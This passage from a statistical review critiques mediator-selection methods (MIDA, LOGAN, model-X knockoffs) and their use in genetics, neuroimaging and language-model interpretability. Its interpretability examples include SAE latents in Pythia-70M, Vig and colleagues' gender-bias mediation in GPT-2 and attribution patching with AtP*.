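3. For each graph in the class, regress the outcome on the candidate, the exposure and the candidate's direct causes in that graph.
4. Average the candidate's coefficients over the graphs and multiply by the exposure's effect on the candidate.

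In the chain, the second step finds that M₁ and M₂ are linked but not which comes first. M₁'s total effect on the outcome is 0.4 if M₁ comes first and 0 if M₂ does. MIDA averages these to 0.2, so its estimate of the effect through M₁ is 0.1, half the true value, however large the sample. The exposure could have settled the direction here. Once M₁ is known, X gives no further information about M₂, which fits X → M₁ → M₂ and rules out the reverse arrow unless effects cancel exactly. MIDA cannot use this fact because its first step removes the exposure.

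Chakrabortty and colleagues assume a linear model without loops or hidden common causes. No candidate may affect the exposure, and the outcome may not affect any candidate. Each candidate must have few direct links to others. They also assume faithfulness, which means every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow, not from effects that happen to cancel. Fan and Lv's hidden variable X₄, whose effects cancelled exactly, violates this assumption.

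In simulations, MIDA ranked mediators better than a version that assumed no arrows between candidates. The number of mediators it found depended heavily on the number of candidates and observations. The table shows the results for lists that Chakrabortty and colleagues made using a rule of thumb for the p-values. The rule has no theoretical guarantee.

| Candidates | Observations | Share of mediators found | Share of the list that was correct |
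|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 500 | 61% | 54% |
| 250 | 5,000 | 82% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 24% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 87% |

Errors in the graph also made the confidence intervals unreliable. For the third of candidates with the strongest effects, 95% intervals covered their target at the intended rate when the researchers supplied the correct equivalence class. When the algorithm estimated the class from 250 candidates, average coverage was 89% with 500 observations and 83% with 5,000. Larger samples make the intervals narrower, so an interval centred on the wrong value is more likely to miss its target.

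Chakrabortty and colleagues then applied MIDA to 104 yeast strains bred from two parents. The exposure was a genetic variant strongly associated with growth in hydrogen peroxide, and the candidates were the activity levels of 813 genes. Six genes had p-values below 0.05, the smallest being 0.022, and none survived correction for multiple tests. The researchers note that the signs of the estimated effects agree with known biology. But six out of 813 is weak evidence, since about 40 non-mediators would pass a 5% threshold if the p-values were uniform. MIDA's p-values tend to be larger than uniform ones when the variant doesn't affect a gene and the gene doesn't affect growth, which helps explain why so few passed.

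### Testing whether any path exists

Measuring only total effects can miss a mediator whose paths cancel out. In an example from Shi and Li (2020), *Testing Mediation Effects Using Logic of Boolean Matrices* (mediators renumbered here), the exposure raises M₁ by 1. This increase directly lowers the outcome by 1, but it also lowers M₂ by 1, which raises the outcome by 1, so the total effect is zero. Shi and Li argue that M₁ should still count as a mediator, and they test whether at least one path from the exposure to the outcome runs through it.

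| | M₁ in the chain | M₁ with cancelling paths |
|---|---|---|
| α times the joint β | 0 | −1 |
| Effect through all its paths together | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does any path run through it? | Yes | Yes |

Their definition suits a researcher who wants to map a mechanism. It is less useful for choosing what to change, because raising M₁ in the second example would not affect the outcome.

With 68 mediators, at least 68! paths, or about 10⁹⁶, could run through any one mediator. Shi and Li avoid listing them by testing separately whether the exposure affects the mediator by any route and whether the mediator affects the outcome by any route. They take the larger of the two p-values, as in the joint significance test.

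For each half of the question, they score a path by its weakest arrow and take the best score over all paths. In the chain, the arrows from X to Y have sizes 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so the path scores 0.5. A path with a missing arrow scores zero. They compute the best score by matrix multiplication, with the minimum replacing multiplication and the maximum replacing addition. When the entries are all zeros and ones, these operations are the logical "and" and "or", hence the title. The advantage of this score is that when no path exists, its estimate cannot exceed the largest error among the estimated arrows. A bootstrap, which simulates the random error many times, estimates how large that error is likely to be.

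The full procedure, LOGAN, splits the sample in half. It estimates a graph on one half by penalised least squares, with a constraint that rules out loops, and discards the arrows estimated as zero. It then re-estimates the remaining arrows on the other half, corrects the estimates for shrinkage and runs the test. Finally, it swaps the halves, repeats the steps and combines the results, with a correction that controls the false discovery rate over all mediators.

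LOGAN works with a single graph instead of a class because Shi and Li assume normal errors with equal variances. In the chain, this assumption determines the direction. After the exposure's effect is removed, the correct order gives both mediators an error variance of 1. The reverse order gives 1.64 for M₂ and 0.61 for M₁. These variances are unequal and their sum is larger, so least squares selects the correct order.

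But the argument depends on the units. If a laboratory records M₁ in units half as large, the values of M₁ double. The correct order then leaves error variances of 4 and 1, which sum to 5, while the reverse order leaves 1.64 and 2.44, which sum to 4.08. Least squares therefore chooses the reverse order.

Shi and Li compared LOGAN with MIDA on simulated data with 50 to 150 mediators. LOGAN found more mediators than MIDA and kept its false positive rate near or below 5% in most cases, though the rate was higher in a few cases with the smallest samples. MIDA had too many false positives even in the larger samples. LOGAN's central assumption is that all errors have the same variance, which was true in every simulation, so the comparison does not show how LOGAN performs when that assumption fails.

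The application of LOGAN tests whether thinning of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mediates the effect of age on cognition. The data cover 68 brain regions in 698 people aged 55 to 94. At a false discovery rate of 10%, LOGAN found one mediator among the 309 people with high levels of amyloid, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, and six among the other 389.

| Group | Regions selected |
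|---|---|
| High amyloid | Right entorhinal |
| Low amyloid | Left entorhinal, left precuneus, left and right superior temporal, right inferior parietal, right superior frontal |

Shi and Li note that earlier research links these regions to memory and Alzheimer's disease. This makes the findings plausible, but six of the seven come from the group without the disease's typical protein deposits, and no region was found in both groups. The analysis also assumes that nothing outside the 68 regions affects both thickness and cognition. Disease of the brain's blood vessels becomes more common with age and could affect both. It would then be a confounder that is itself affected by the exposure.

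### What observational data leave open

If the variances are unequal, Shi and Li propose testing every graph in the equivalence class and using the largest test statistic. A positive result means that the candidate mediates in at least one compatible graph, which may not be the true one. For example, if X changes M₂, and M₂ changes both M₁ and the outcome, then M₁ is not a mediator because it does not affect the outcome. But a graph in which X affects both M₁ and M₂, and M₁ affects M₂, can fit equally well, and in that graph M₁ is a mediator.

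Researchers often use outside knowledge to decide which way the arrows point. *Causal discovery identifies pathways linking physical activity to dementia risk* (2026) uses UK Biobank data and imposes constraints, such as that nothing else in the graph affects demographic factors. An algorithm then removes the link between two variables if they appear independent given some set of other variables. The effect along each remaining chain is the product of the effects along its arrows. The researchers repeat the search on resampled data to see which arrows recur. This exposes arrows that depend on a few participants, but it doesn't reveal errors from a wrong constraint or a hidden common cause, which affect every resample in the same way.

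MIDA and LOGAN both fail when there are hidden common causes. Neither allows an arrow from the outcome back to a candidate, so both would attribute the association between M₃ and Y to an effect of M₃. Combining the candidates does not solve this problem. Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami's *MediEncoder* treats the measured mediators as noisy measurements of a few underlying ones, which it learns with a neural network, but it still has to assume that no hidden variable confounds the underlying mediators with the outcome and that the exposure does not affect any confounder of that relationship.

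Chakrabortty and colleagues see their estimates mainly as a way to decide which experiments to run first. In the examples above, a few experiments would be enough. Raising M₁ moves M₂ by 0.8, while raising M₂ leaves M₁ unchanged, so the arrow runs from M₁ to M₂. Raising M₃ leaves the outcome unchanged, so their association is not due to an effect of M₃ on the outcome.

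## Knockoffs: false discovery control for mediators and for the latents of a small language model

Most of the methods so far limit false selections by computing p-values, which can be badly wrong when there are many candidates, even if the observations outnumber them. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated 500 observations of a yes-or-no outcome and 200 candidates unrelated to it. In logistic regression, the usual method for such outcomes, a candidate's p-value fell below 0.05 in 17% of the data sets instead of the expected 5%. Their alternative, model-X knockoffs, avoids p-values by adding a synthetic twin of each candidate to the regression and using the twins to estimate how many selections are false.

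### A synthetic twin for every candidate

Candès and colleagues call a candidate null if it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other candidates carry. In the linear model, this means its β in the joint equation is zero.

A shuffled copy of each candidate is not a good enough control, because shuffling destroys the candidate's correlations with the other candidates. The lasso can give a null candidate a non-zero coefficient just because it correlates with relevant ones. Its shuffled copy would not get one for that reason, so the null candidate would look better than its control.

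A knockoff twin keeps these correlations. If the candidates are standardised and jointly normal, the twin M̃ⱼ of candidate Mⱼ satisfies

cov(M̃ⱼ, Mₖ) = cov(M̃ⱼ, M̃ₖ) = cov(Mⱼ, Mₖ) for every other candidate k

cov(M̃ⱼ, Mⱼ) = 1 − sⱼ

where sⱼ is a number that the researcher chooses. A computer generates the twins as weighted combinations of the real candidates plus fresh random noise. It does not use the outcome, so the twins add no information about it. For candidates with other distributions, the requirement is that swapping any of them with their twins must leave the joint distribution of all candidates and twins unchanged.

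A larger s makes each twin less like its original, so relevant candidates are easier to detect. Correlations among the candidates limit how large s can be. If two candidates have a correlation of 0.5, s can be 1 for both, and each twin is then uncorrelated with its original. If their correlation is 0.9 and both have the same s, it can be at most 0.2, which gives each twin a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original.

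### Choosing the threshold

The researcher fits one regression, such as the lasso, to the candidates and twins together, and computes for each candidate

Wⱼ = |coefficient of Mⱼ| − |coefficient of M̃ⱼ|

A null candidate and its twin are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. A relevant candidate tends to have a positive W. The number of null candidates with W above some value t should therefore be about the same as the number below −t, and the researcher can estimate it by counting all the candidates below −t. The rule called knockoff+ selects every candidate with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t that satisfies

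(1 + number of candidates with W ≤ −t) / (number of candidates with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target FDR.

Suppose the target is 10%, 40 candidates have a W of at least 0.20, and 3 have a W of −0.20 or less. The ratio at 0.20 is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%, which meets the target. If the counts at 0.15 are 50 and 6, the ratio is (1 + 6)/50, or 14%, which is too high. If no lower threshold meets the target either, the rule selects those 40 candidates.

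Because of the added 1, knockoff+ selects either nothing or at least 1/q candidates, which is 10 for a target of 10% and 20 for a target of 5%. In Lin's simulations, which had five mediators and a 5% target, knockoff+ would usually have selected nothing. The method works best when many candidates are relevant.

Candès and colleagues prove that knockoff+ keeps the FDR at or below q for any number of observations and candidates, and for any relationship between the candidates and the outcome. The guarantee requires that the observations are independent and that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the candidates. Candès and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable when there is plenty of data on the candidates without outcomes. Language models fit this description well, since anyone can record a model's latents on as much text as they like.

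The guarantee does not cover causal errors. In the previous section's example, knockoffs with perfect twins would still tend to select M₃, which does not affect the outcome, and leave out M₁, which does.

### Separate twins for the two paths

Knockoffs in this form have no exposure. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free High Dimensional Mediator Selection with False Discovery Rate Control*, adapt them to mediation as follows:

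1. For each candidate separately, generate a twin that is independent of the exposure once the covariates are known. Regress the exposure on the candidate, its twin and the covariates, and subtract the twin's importance from the candidate's.
2. Generate a second set of twins for all the candidates jointly, taking the exposure and the covariates into account. Fit a model of the outcome to the candidates, these twins, the exposure and the covariates, and subtract the importances again.
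3. Multiply each candidate's two differences and apply the knockoff+ rule to the products.

If a candidate lacks either path, the difference in importance between it and its twin on that path is equally likely to be positive or negative, and so is the product of its two differences. The method therefore covers candidates that lack the first path, the second or both, without estimating the proportion of each as HDMT must. A candidate also gets a positive product when its twin is more important on both paths. This does not distort the count of false discoveries, because null candidates are as likely to have negative products as positive ones.

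The proof requires many candidates whose statistics for the exposure path are only weakly dependent. It also requires computing the two differences on separate parts of the data. Wang and colleagues suggest that this split may be unnecessary in practice, because the FDR generally stayed under control in their simulations without it.

The model of the outcome can be a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can detect curved relationships and interactions. Candès and colleagues illustrate why interactions matter with an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but the two together determine it.

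Wang and colleagues tested two such cases in simulations with 1,000 people, 21 mediators and a target FDR of 20%. In one case the outcome depended on products of pairs of candidates, and in the other on the cosine of each candidate. The table gives the range of results over different effect sizes and correlations. eHIMA is a faster successor of HIMA2.

| Outcome depends on | Method | Mediators found | False discovery rate |
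|---|---|---|---|
| Products, 100 candidates | Knockoffs with random forest | 75–87% | 8–12% |
| Products, 100 candidates | HIMA2 | 1–3% | 3–11% |
| Products, 100 candidates | eHIMA | 3–6% | 27–47% |
| Cosines, 400 candidates | Knockoffs with random forest | 62–90% | 10–16% |
| Cosines, 400 candidates | HIMA2 | Under 1% | 0–7% |
| Cosines, 400 candidates | eHIMA | 5–13% | 39–61% |

HIMA2 and eHIMA fit linear equations, so they had almost no chance of finding these mediators. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of a random forest more than the benefit of twins. Wang and colleagues found that, with a linear outcome, the established methods performed about as well as theirs, though theirs found the most mediators when the exposure's effects were weak.

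### Sex, brain structure and dementia

Wang and colleagues then looked for brain measurements that mediate the relationship between sex and cognitive decline in 1,097 people with mild cognitive impairment from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The candidates were 555 measures from brain scans, such as the volume of a region or the thickness of the cortex. The outcomes were changes in three cognitive scores over up to 17 years. The researchers adjusted for age, set the target FDR at 20%, and modelled each outcome once with a random forest and once with the lasso.

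All six lists include the volumes of the left hippocampus and the left amygdala. In the lasso analysis of a clinical rating of dementia, the left hippocampus has an α of −0.52 and a β of −0.13 in standardised units. Women had smaller volumes than men, and smaller volumes were associated with more decline.

Each of the six lists contains exactly five measures, the fewest that knockoff+ can select at a target of 20%, so their lengths may reflect this minimum as much as anything about the brain. Some of the selections also look weak. For a test of memory and language, the random forest's five selections include the volume of white matter in the left inferior temporal lobe, which has an estimated β of 0.006 and a p-value of 0.9.

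Another difficulty is that men have larger heads on average, and the analysis adjusted only for age. The lasso also selected brain stem volume, which has an α of −0.955, and a larger brain stem went with more decline. That pattern would arise if decline depended on the size of the hippocampus relative to the head, and brain stem volume acted as a measure of head size. Wang and colleagues conclude that women lose hippocampal volume faster, but they measured volume only at the start of the study, when women had smaller volumes. The evidence of faster loss comes from other studies.

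### Sentiment latents in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar used knockoffs to test which SAE latents in Pythia-70M carry real information about a task. Enkhbayar ran the model on 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative, recorded the 32,768 latents for layer 3, and kept the 512 with the highest average activation. After generating a knockoff for each of these, Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to predict the label from the latents and their knockoffs.

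With a target FDR of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and one more would raise the ratio above the target.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents examined carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. Enkhbayar also states that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false. The FDR is an average over repeated data sets and twins, so more than 10% of any one list can be false. The study used a single random seed, and new twins would probably have given a somewhat different list.

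A more basic problem is that the outcome is a human label. The model never had to judge the reviews, and ablating a latent could not change a label already assigned. The wording of a sentence influences both the label and the latents, so a latent can be associated with the label even if the model never uses that latent in its answers. At best, the selected latents contain information about sentiment. To look for mediators, the study would have needed an outcome from the model itself, such as the probability of "good" minus the probability of "bad" as the next word after each review. Enkhbayar did not intervene on any latent, and acknowledges that the associations do not establish causal importance.

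The first cut ignores the labels, so it doesn't make the later test overconfident in the way that HIMA's screen can. But it keeps only 1.6% of the latents and favours those that are active often. The latent with the third-highest W was a strong predictor even though it was active in only 5% of the sentences, so the cut may have removed other rare but informative latents. Enkhbayar reduced the list because estimating the covariances requires more observations than candidates. Unlabelled text would work for that estimate, so a study could keep far more latents without labelling more reviews.

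A latent that was not selected may still carry a signal too weak to pass the threshold, or it may duplicate information in another latent, which makes it null even if the model uses it. The study's counts suggest that the selection missed some informative latents. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. If null latents split evenly, at least 332 − 180 = 152 latents should be informative, compared with about 117 true discoveries expected among the 129 selected. The gap is less than two standard errors, so the evidence is weak.

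A negative W gives no reason to think that a latent is misleading, because half of all null latents should have one by chance. The method depends on this to estimate its errors. Enkhbayar, however, interprets the most negative values, which reach −0.445, as a sign of misleading latents whose relationship with sentiment is spurious.

The average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, but this is weaker evidence of a separation between signal and noise than Enkhbayar suggests. Selecting the top quarter of values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero would already give a ratio of about 2.

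The other figure is 77.4% accuracy at predicting the labels of the same sentences used to fit the classifier. The paper describes this classifier in one place as using only the 129 selected latents, and in another as using all 512 latents and their twins. The difference matters because an unpenalised least-squares classifier fitted to 4,096 random labels would get about 72% of them right using 1,024 columns of pure noise, and about 57% using 129. The lasso penalty would lower both figures, and choosing the 129 latents on the same data would raise the second. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided the problem.

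### Sparse latents and Gaussian twins

Enkhbayar writes that the method does not assume normality, but also writes in the abstract that the guarantee relies on a Gaussian surrogate for the distribution of the latents. The study generated the twins from the latents' means and covariances, which fully describe a normal distribution but leave out much about a sparse one. The latent active in 5% of the sentences is exactly zero in the rest and averages about 3 when active. Its twin contains normally distributed noise, so it is practically never exactly zero.

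How much this matters depends on the data. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested twins of this kind with 100 candidates, 30 of them relevant, and a target FDR of 10%. The twins kept the FDR under control for simulated genetic data with the values 0, 1 and 2, and for a mixture of normal distributions. They failed for a distribution with many extreme values and for one in which, in each sample, a random subset of the candidates all take the same nonzero value and the rest are zero. Like SAE latents, this last distribution has mostly zero values, but active SAE latents do not all share one value.

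A calculation suggests why the twins fail in that case. Suppose 10 of the 100 candidates are active at a time. An irrelevant candidate and a relevant one are rarely active together, but when they are, both values are large. Their sample covariance therefore varies about one and a half times as much as that between the irrelevant candidate's twin and the relevant candidate. The irrelevant candidate tends to have a larger chance association with the outcome than its twin, so large positive values of W are more common than large negative ones. Counting the negative values then underestimates the number of false discoveries.

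Other simulations are more favourable. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025), Gaussian knockoffs generally kept the FDR at its 20% target when the candidates were yes-or-no variables made by cutting normal variables at a threshold. The statisticians who developed knockoffs for genetic data write in a *Rejoinder* (2019) that the method is typically quite robust, though assuming the wrong distribution can inflate the errors.

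Enkhbayar's twins may also have been too similar to the latents. The study used the same s for every latent, set to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix or 0.95, whichever was less. Candès and colleagues warn that this eigenvalue tends to be extremely small when there are many candidates. The method then has very little power because the twins are almost copies of the originals. Enkhbayar does not report the value of s. If it was very small, a list of 129 would be surprising and a reason to doubt the twins.

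*Deep Knockoffs* describes a check that would help settle the matter. The researcher keeps the real latents and their knockoffs but replaces the labels with artificial ones generated from a known subset of the latents. Repeating the selection many times shows how often it picks latents outside that subset. The check would need no new real labels and no further runs of the language model.

Better knockoffs are also possible. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) constructs them for counts that are often zero, such as counts of gut bacteria. It fits a distribution with extra zeros to each variable and links these distributions through correlated normal variables. SAE latents are not counts, so their active values would need a different distribution, but the same construction could reproduce their zeros.

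Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, avoid modelling the candidates' distribution. They fit a predictor on one part of the data and measure, on another part, how much its error grows when they set a candidate to a constant. For a null candidate, the estimated change is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so a similar threshold rule applies. The procedure resembles ablation, but it changes the input to a fitted predictor and leaves the language model unchanged, so it would not show which latents affect the language model's output either.

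### The case for multiple testing in interpretability

In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by twelve statisticians, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue that research on the insides of language models needs methods of this general kind. They compare finding the few components behind a behaviour to selecting a few variables from very many, and note that SAEs can yield tens of millions of candidate features. Many current findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises the concern that researchers have picked the best-looking cases or fitted their interpretations to particular inputs.

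They propose that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for circuits, the small groups of components thought to produce a behaviour. They also suggest a measure of how much of a behaviour a circuit explains, similar to the share of variance explained in a regression. A third proposal is to infer how components influence one another by combining recorded activations with ablations, using tools such as penalised regression.

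As with methylation sites, testing tens of thousands of latents one at a time would produce many false positives even if none were related to the outcome. Using more prompts would not reduce the number of false positives, but it would shrink their estimated effects towards zero. An investigator who can run thousands of new prompts can therefore discard most false positives by requiring an effect of a useful size. Formal corrections matter more when there are few examples or each test takes a lot of resources.

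Interventions need such corrections too, because an effect measured on a few prompts may not hold on others. Investigators often scan many components and use the results so far to decide what to test next, but ordinary confidence intervals assume that they fixed the number of tests and prompts in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid whenever the investigator chooses to stop. It also cites work by Makelov and colleagues on a different error, in which patching part of an activation changes the output through a normally dormant pathway. An investigator could then credit the patched part with a role it does not have in normal use, and testing more prompts would not correct the mistake.

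## Gender bias in GPT-2: ranking components by intervening on each one

Enkhbayar used a human label as the outcome and left the latents unchanged. In their 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues took the outcome from the model's own predictions and changed each candidate mediator to measure its effect. They mainly studied GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small, one of the smaller versions, has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and 144 attention heads.

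### Changing "nurse" to "man"

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". The outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it. For the nurse prompt, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.

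The exposure is a change of one word. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the probability of "he" to 31.5% and lowers that of "she" to 2.4%, so the ratio of the two rises from 0.14 to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For professions with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", the replacement is "woman".

To measure each neuron's indirect effect, the researchers ran the original prompt but gave the neuron, at the position of "nurse", the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, they ran the prompt with "man" and gave the neuron its value for "nurse". Each effect is again the proportional change in the ratio, averaged over the prompts. For example, if changing one neuron in the original prompt raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, its indirect effect on that prompt would be 0.5.

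The experiments on attention heads used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the stereotype because it makes "she" the nurse, while "was screaming" goes against it by making "she" the farmer. The exposure changes "she" to "he". The mediator is a head's attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each earlier word.

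The neuron experiment measures the model's response to the meaning of "man" as well as its bias. "Man" is male by definition, so replacing "nurse" with "man" would change the pronoun probabilities even in a model with no stereotype about nurses. If such a model gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", the ratio would start at 1 and the total effect would still be 12.1. Some neurons with large indirect effects may therefore represent the meaning of "man" and have little to do with stereotypes.

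### Ten heads and 4% of the neurons

In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 attention heads together had as much effect as changing all of them. Some of the other 134 heads increase the effect and many reduce it, so their contributions largely cancel out when all the heads are changed. In a randomly initialised copy of the model, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads, so the concentration comes from training.

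Vig and colleagues obtained these results on sentences they had selected by total effect. They dropped every sentence with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The top heads overlapped considerably with those in other versions of the data, so the selection probably affects the size of the effects more than the ranking of the heads.

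Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the first layer or in the word embeddings, the model's first representation of each word. This is partly a result of the design, because the exposure changes a single word and that change enters the model at these early stages.

The separate effects of the attention heads added up to within about 11% of the effect of changing all heads at once, but the separate effects of the neurons added up to far less than their joint effect.

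| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | Effect of changing all neurons | Sum needed if small effects multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another, but part of the gap comes from measuring effects as changes in a ratio. If each of 100 neurons raised the ratio by 4%, their effects would add up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 50. The last column gives the natural logarithm of one plus the joint effect, which is roughly the sum expected if many small effects multiplied this way. The observed sum is close to this value for GPT-2 small, but a substantial gap remains for the two largest models. Some interaction is likely even in GPT-2 small, because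 a path can run through neurons in several layers, and counting it more than once should make the sum too large.

### Top-k and greedy selection

Finding the best set of ten heads would mean trying about 10¹⁵ combinations. Vig and colleagues compared two shortcuts. Top-k selection measures each head's effect once and keeps the k heads with the largest effects. Greedy selection starts with the strongest head, then repeatedly measures how much each remaining head would add to the selected set and includes the one that adds the most.

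Top-k selection works like SIS, but it ranks components by the effect of intervening on each one instead of by correlation. Greedy selection resembles iterated SIS, which scores each remaining candidate by what it adds to those already chosen. Greedy selection avoids choosing redundant heads, and it can find a head that matters only after another has been changed.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible effect if every addition helps, and helps less as the set grows. Vig and colleagues point out that their outcome does not meet these conditions, since some heads reduce the effect.

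Greedy selection also takes many more runs. Selecting ten of 144 heads this way takes 1,395 interventions per prompt, while ranking them once takes 144. GPT-2 small has about 10,000 neurons of the kind Vig and colleagues studied, so selecting 4% of them greedily would take nearly four million interventions per prompt. They therefore used only top-k selection for neurons, in groups of 96. This is unfortunate, because the two procedures have little room to differ for heads, whose effects nearly add up, but could differ much more for neurons, whose effects do not.

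### Replacing a million runs with a gradient

Testing each candidate even once becomes impractical in larger models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each neuron separately at each token position, and each test requires another run of the model.

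Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a few runs. Let F(m) be the outcome when the model reads the original prompt and one activation has the value m. Its normal value is m₀, and its value on the changed prompt is m₁. Patching measures

F(m₁) − F(m₀)

If the change is small, the outcome moves approximately along a straight line:

F(m₁) ≈ F(m₀) + (m₁ − m₀) × F′(m₀)

where F′(m₀) is the slope of the outcome at the normal value. Subtracting F(m₀) from both sides gives the estimate:

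effect ≈ (m₁ − m₀) × F′(m₀)

For a component that outputs a list of numbers, the estimate is the sum of these products over the list. One run on each prompt gives m₀ and m₁ for every component. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, then gives every slope. For a million candidates and one pair of prompts, the counts are as follows.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Backward passes |
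|---|---|---|
| Patch every candidate | 1,000,002 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, then patch the top 1,000 | 1,002 | 1 |

With 100 pairs of prompts, attribution patching needs 200 forward and 100 backward passes, while patching every candidate needs about 100 million forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so patching every candidate takes about 250,000 times as much computation as attribution patching.

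Kramár and colleagues recommend the combination in the last row. Patching the leading candidates one at a time removes those whose effects the gradient overestimated, but it cannot recover a component that the gradient ranked too low. As in SIS, the main risk is that the first step discards something relevant.

### Two kinds of miss and their repairs

Gradients are unreliable when attention is saturated, meaning that a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. Suppose the head's score for this token, relative to the alternatives, is 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the changed one. The weight is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so it falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, when the true change is −0.50.

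AtP*, the improved method, fixes this by computing the change in the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. The extra computation for all heads and tokens together is less than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, AtP* removed most of the serious misses among attention components on a prompt about which country a city is in.

A component can also affect the outcome by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through a later layer is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the effect through that layer by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

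To deal with this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and adds up the absolute values of the estimates. In a model with 12 layers, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by one less than the number of layers, which gives 1.10/11 = 0.10. This equals the true effect by coincidence here, but any figure of this size would keep the component high enough on the list for someone to test it.

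They examined the three largest misses among neurons that this step corrected in Pythia-12B. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its miss must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect routes that cancelled each other.

The extra backward passes are not always worthwhile, because cancellation depends on the prompt and averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for single pairs of prompts, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons when many pairs are available. They evaluated the rankings but not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

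### A bound on what the ranking missed

Either repair can still miss an important component, so Kramár and colleagues add a check. They patch random sets of components. For each component outside the top of the list, they compare the average result when the set includes it with the average when it does not. They then use a t-test to put an upper limit on the effect of any discarded component, at a confidence level such as 99%.

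The test uses the largest p-value among the discarded components because, as in the joint significance test for α and β, a conclusion about every component requires evidence about each one.

This bound is the closest counterpart to Fan and Lv's sure screening property. It is more useful in one respect, because Kramár and colleagues calculate it for the model and prompts at hand, whereas Fan and Lv's theorem depends on unknown constants. If the bound is 0.05, for instance, the investigator can stop if smaller effects do not matter.

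The calculation assumes that the effect of patching a set of components is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two components have no effect separately but change the outcome by 1 when patched together. If each random set includes 1% of the components, the estimated effect of each of the two will be about 0.01. This is close to their separate effects of 0, but it doesn't reveal their joint effect of 1.

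### When another component takes over

Such pairs can arise through self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the outcome, and head B normally adds nothing but adds 0.9 if A's contribution is missing.

| Removed | Fall in the outcome |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 1.0 |

Top-k selection would rank A low and B last, although A produces the whole effect in normal use. Greedy selection would rank B highly only after choosing A, and every head with a separate effect above 0.1 would initially rank ahead of A. Changing Fan and Lv's hidden variable alone would have revealed its effect, but here the experiment itself triggers the compensation.

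*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that this happens. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues observed that when they removed important attention heads, others contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues had already found similar backup heads in GPT-2 small. Another group found that several parallel routes in Llama-2 7B, a larger model from Meta, contributed the same answer during step-by-step reasoning.

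For the two neurons with high direct effects in Pythia-12B, later components cancelled about 81% and 92% of the direct effect, if the direct and total effects had the same sign. These figures come from patching, and they could reflect a backup that becomes active or a component that always subtracts part of what an earlier one adds.

Ranking components by their direct effect would put A at the top, and Kramár and colleagues note that direct effects are easy to compute for every component. But a component that works only through others, as every component at an earlier token position does, has no direct effect. Testing every pair is feasible for 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, but a million candidates would form about 500 billion.

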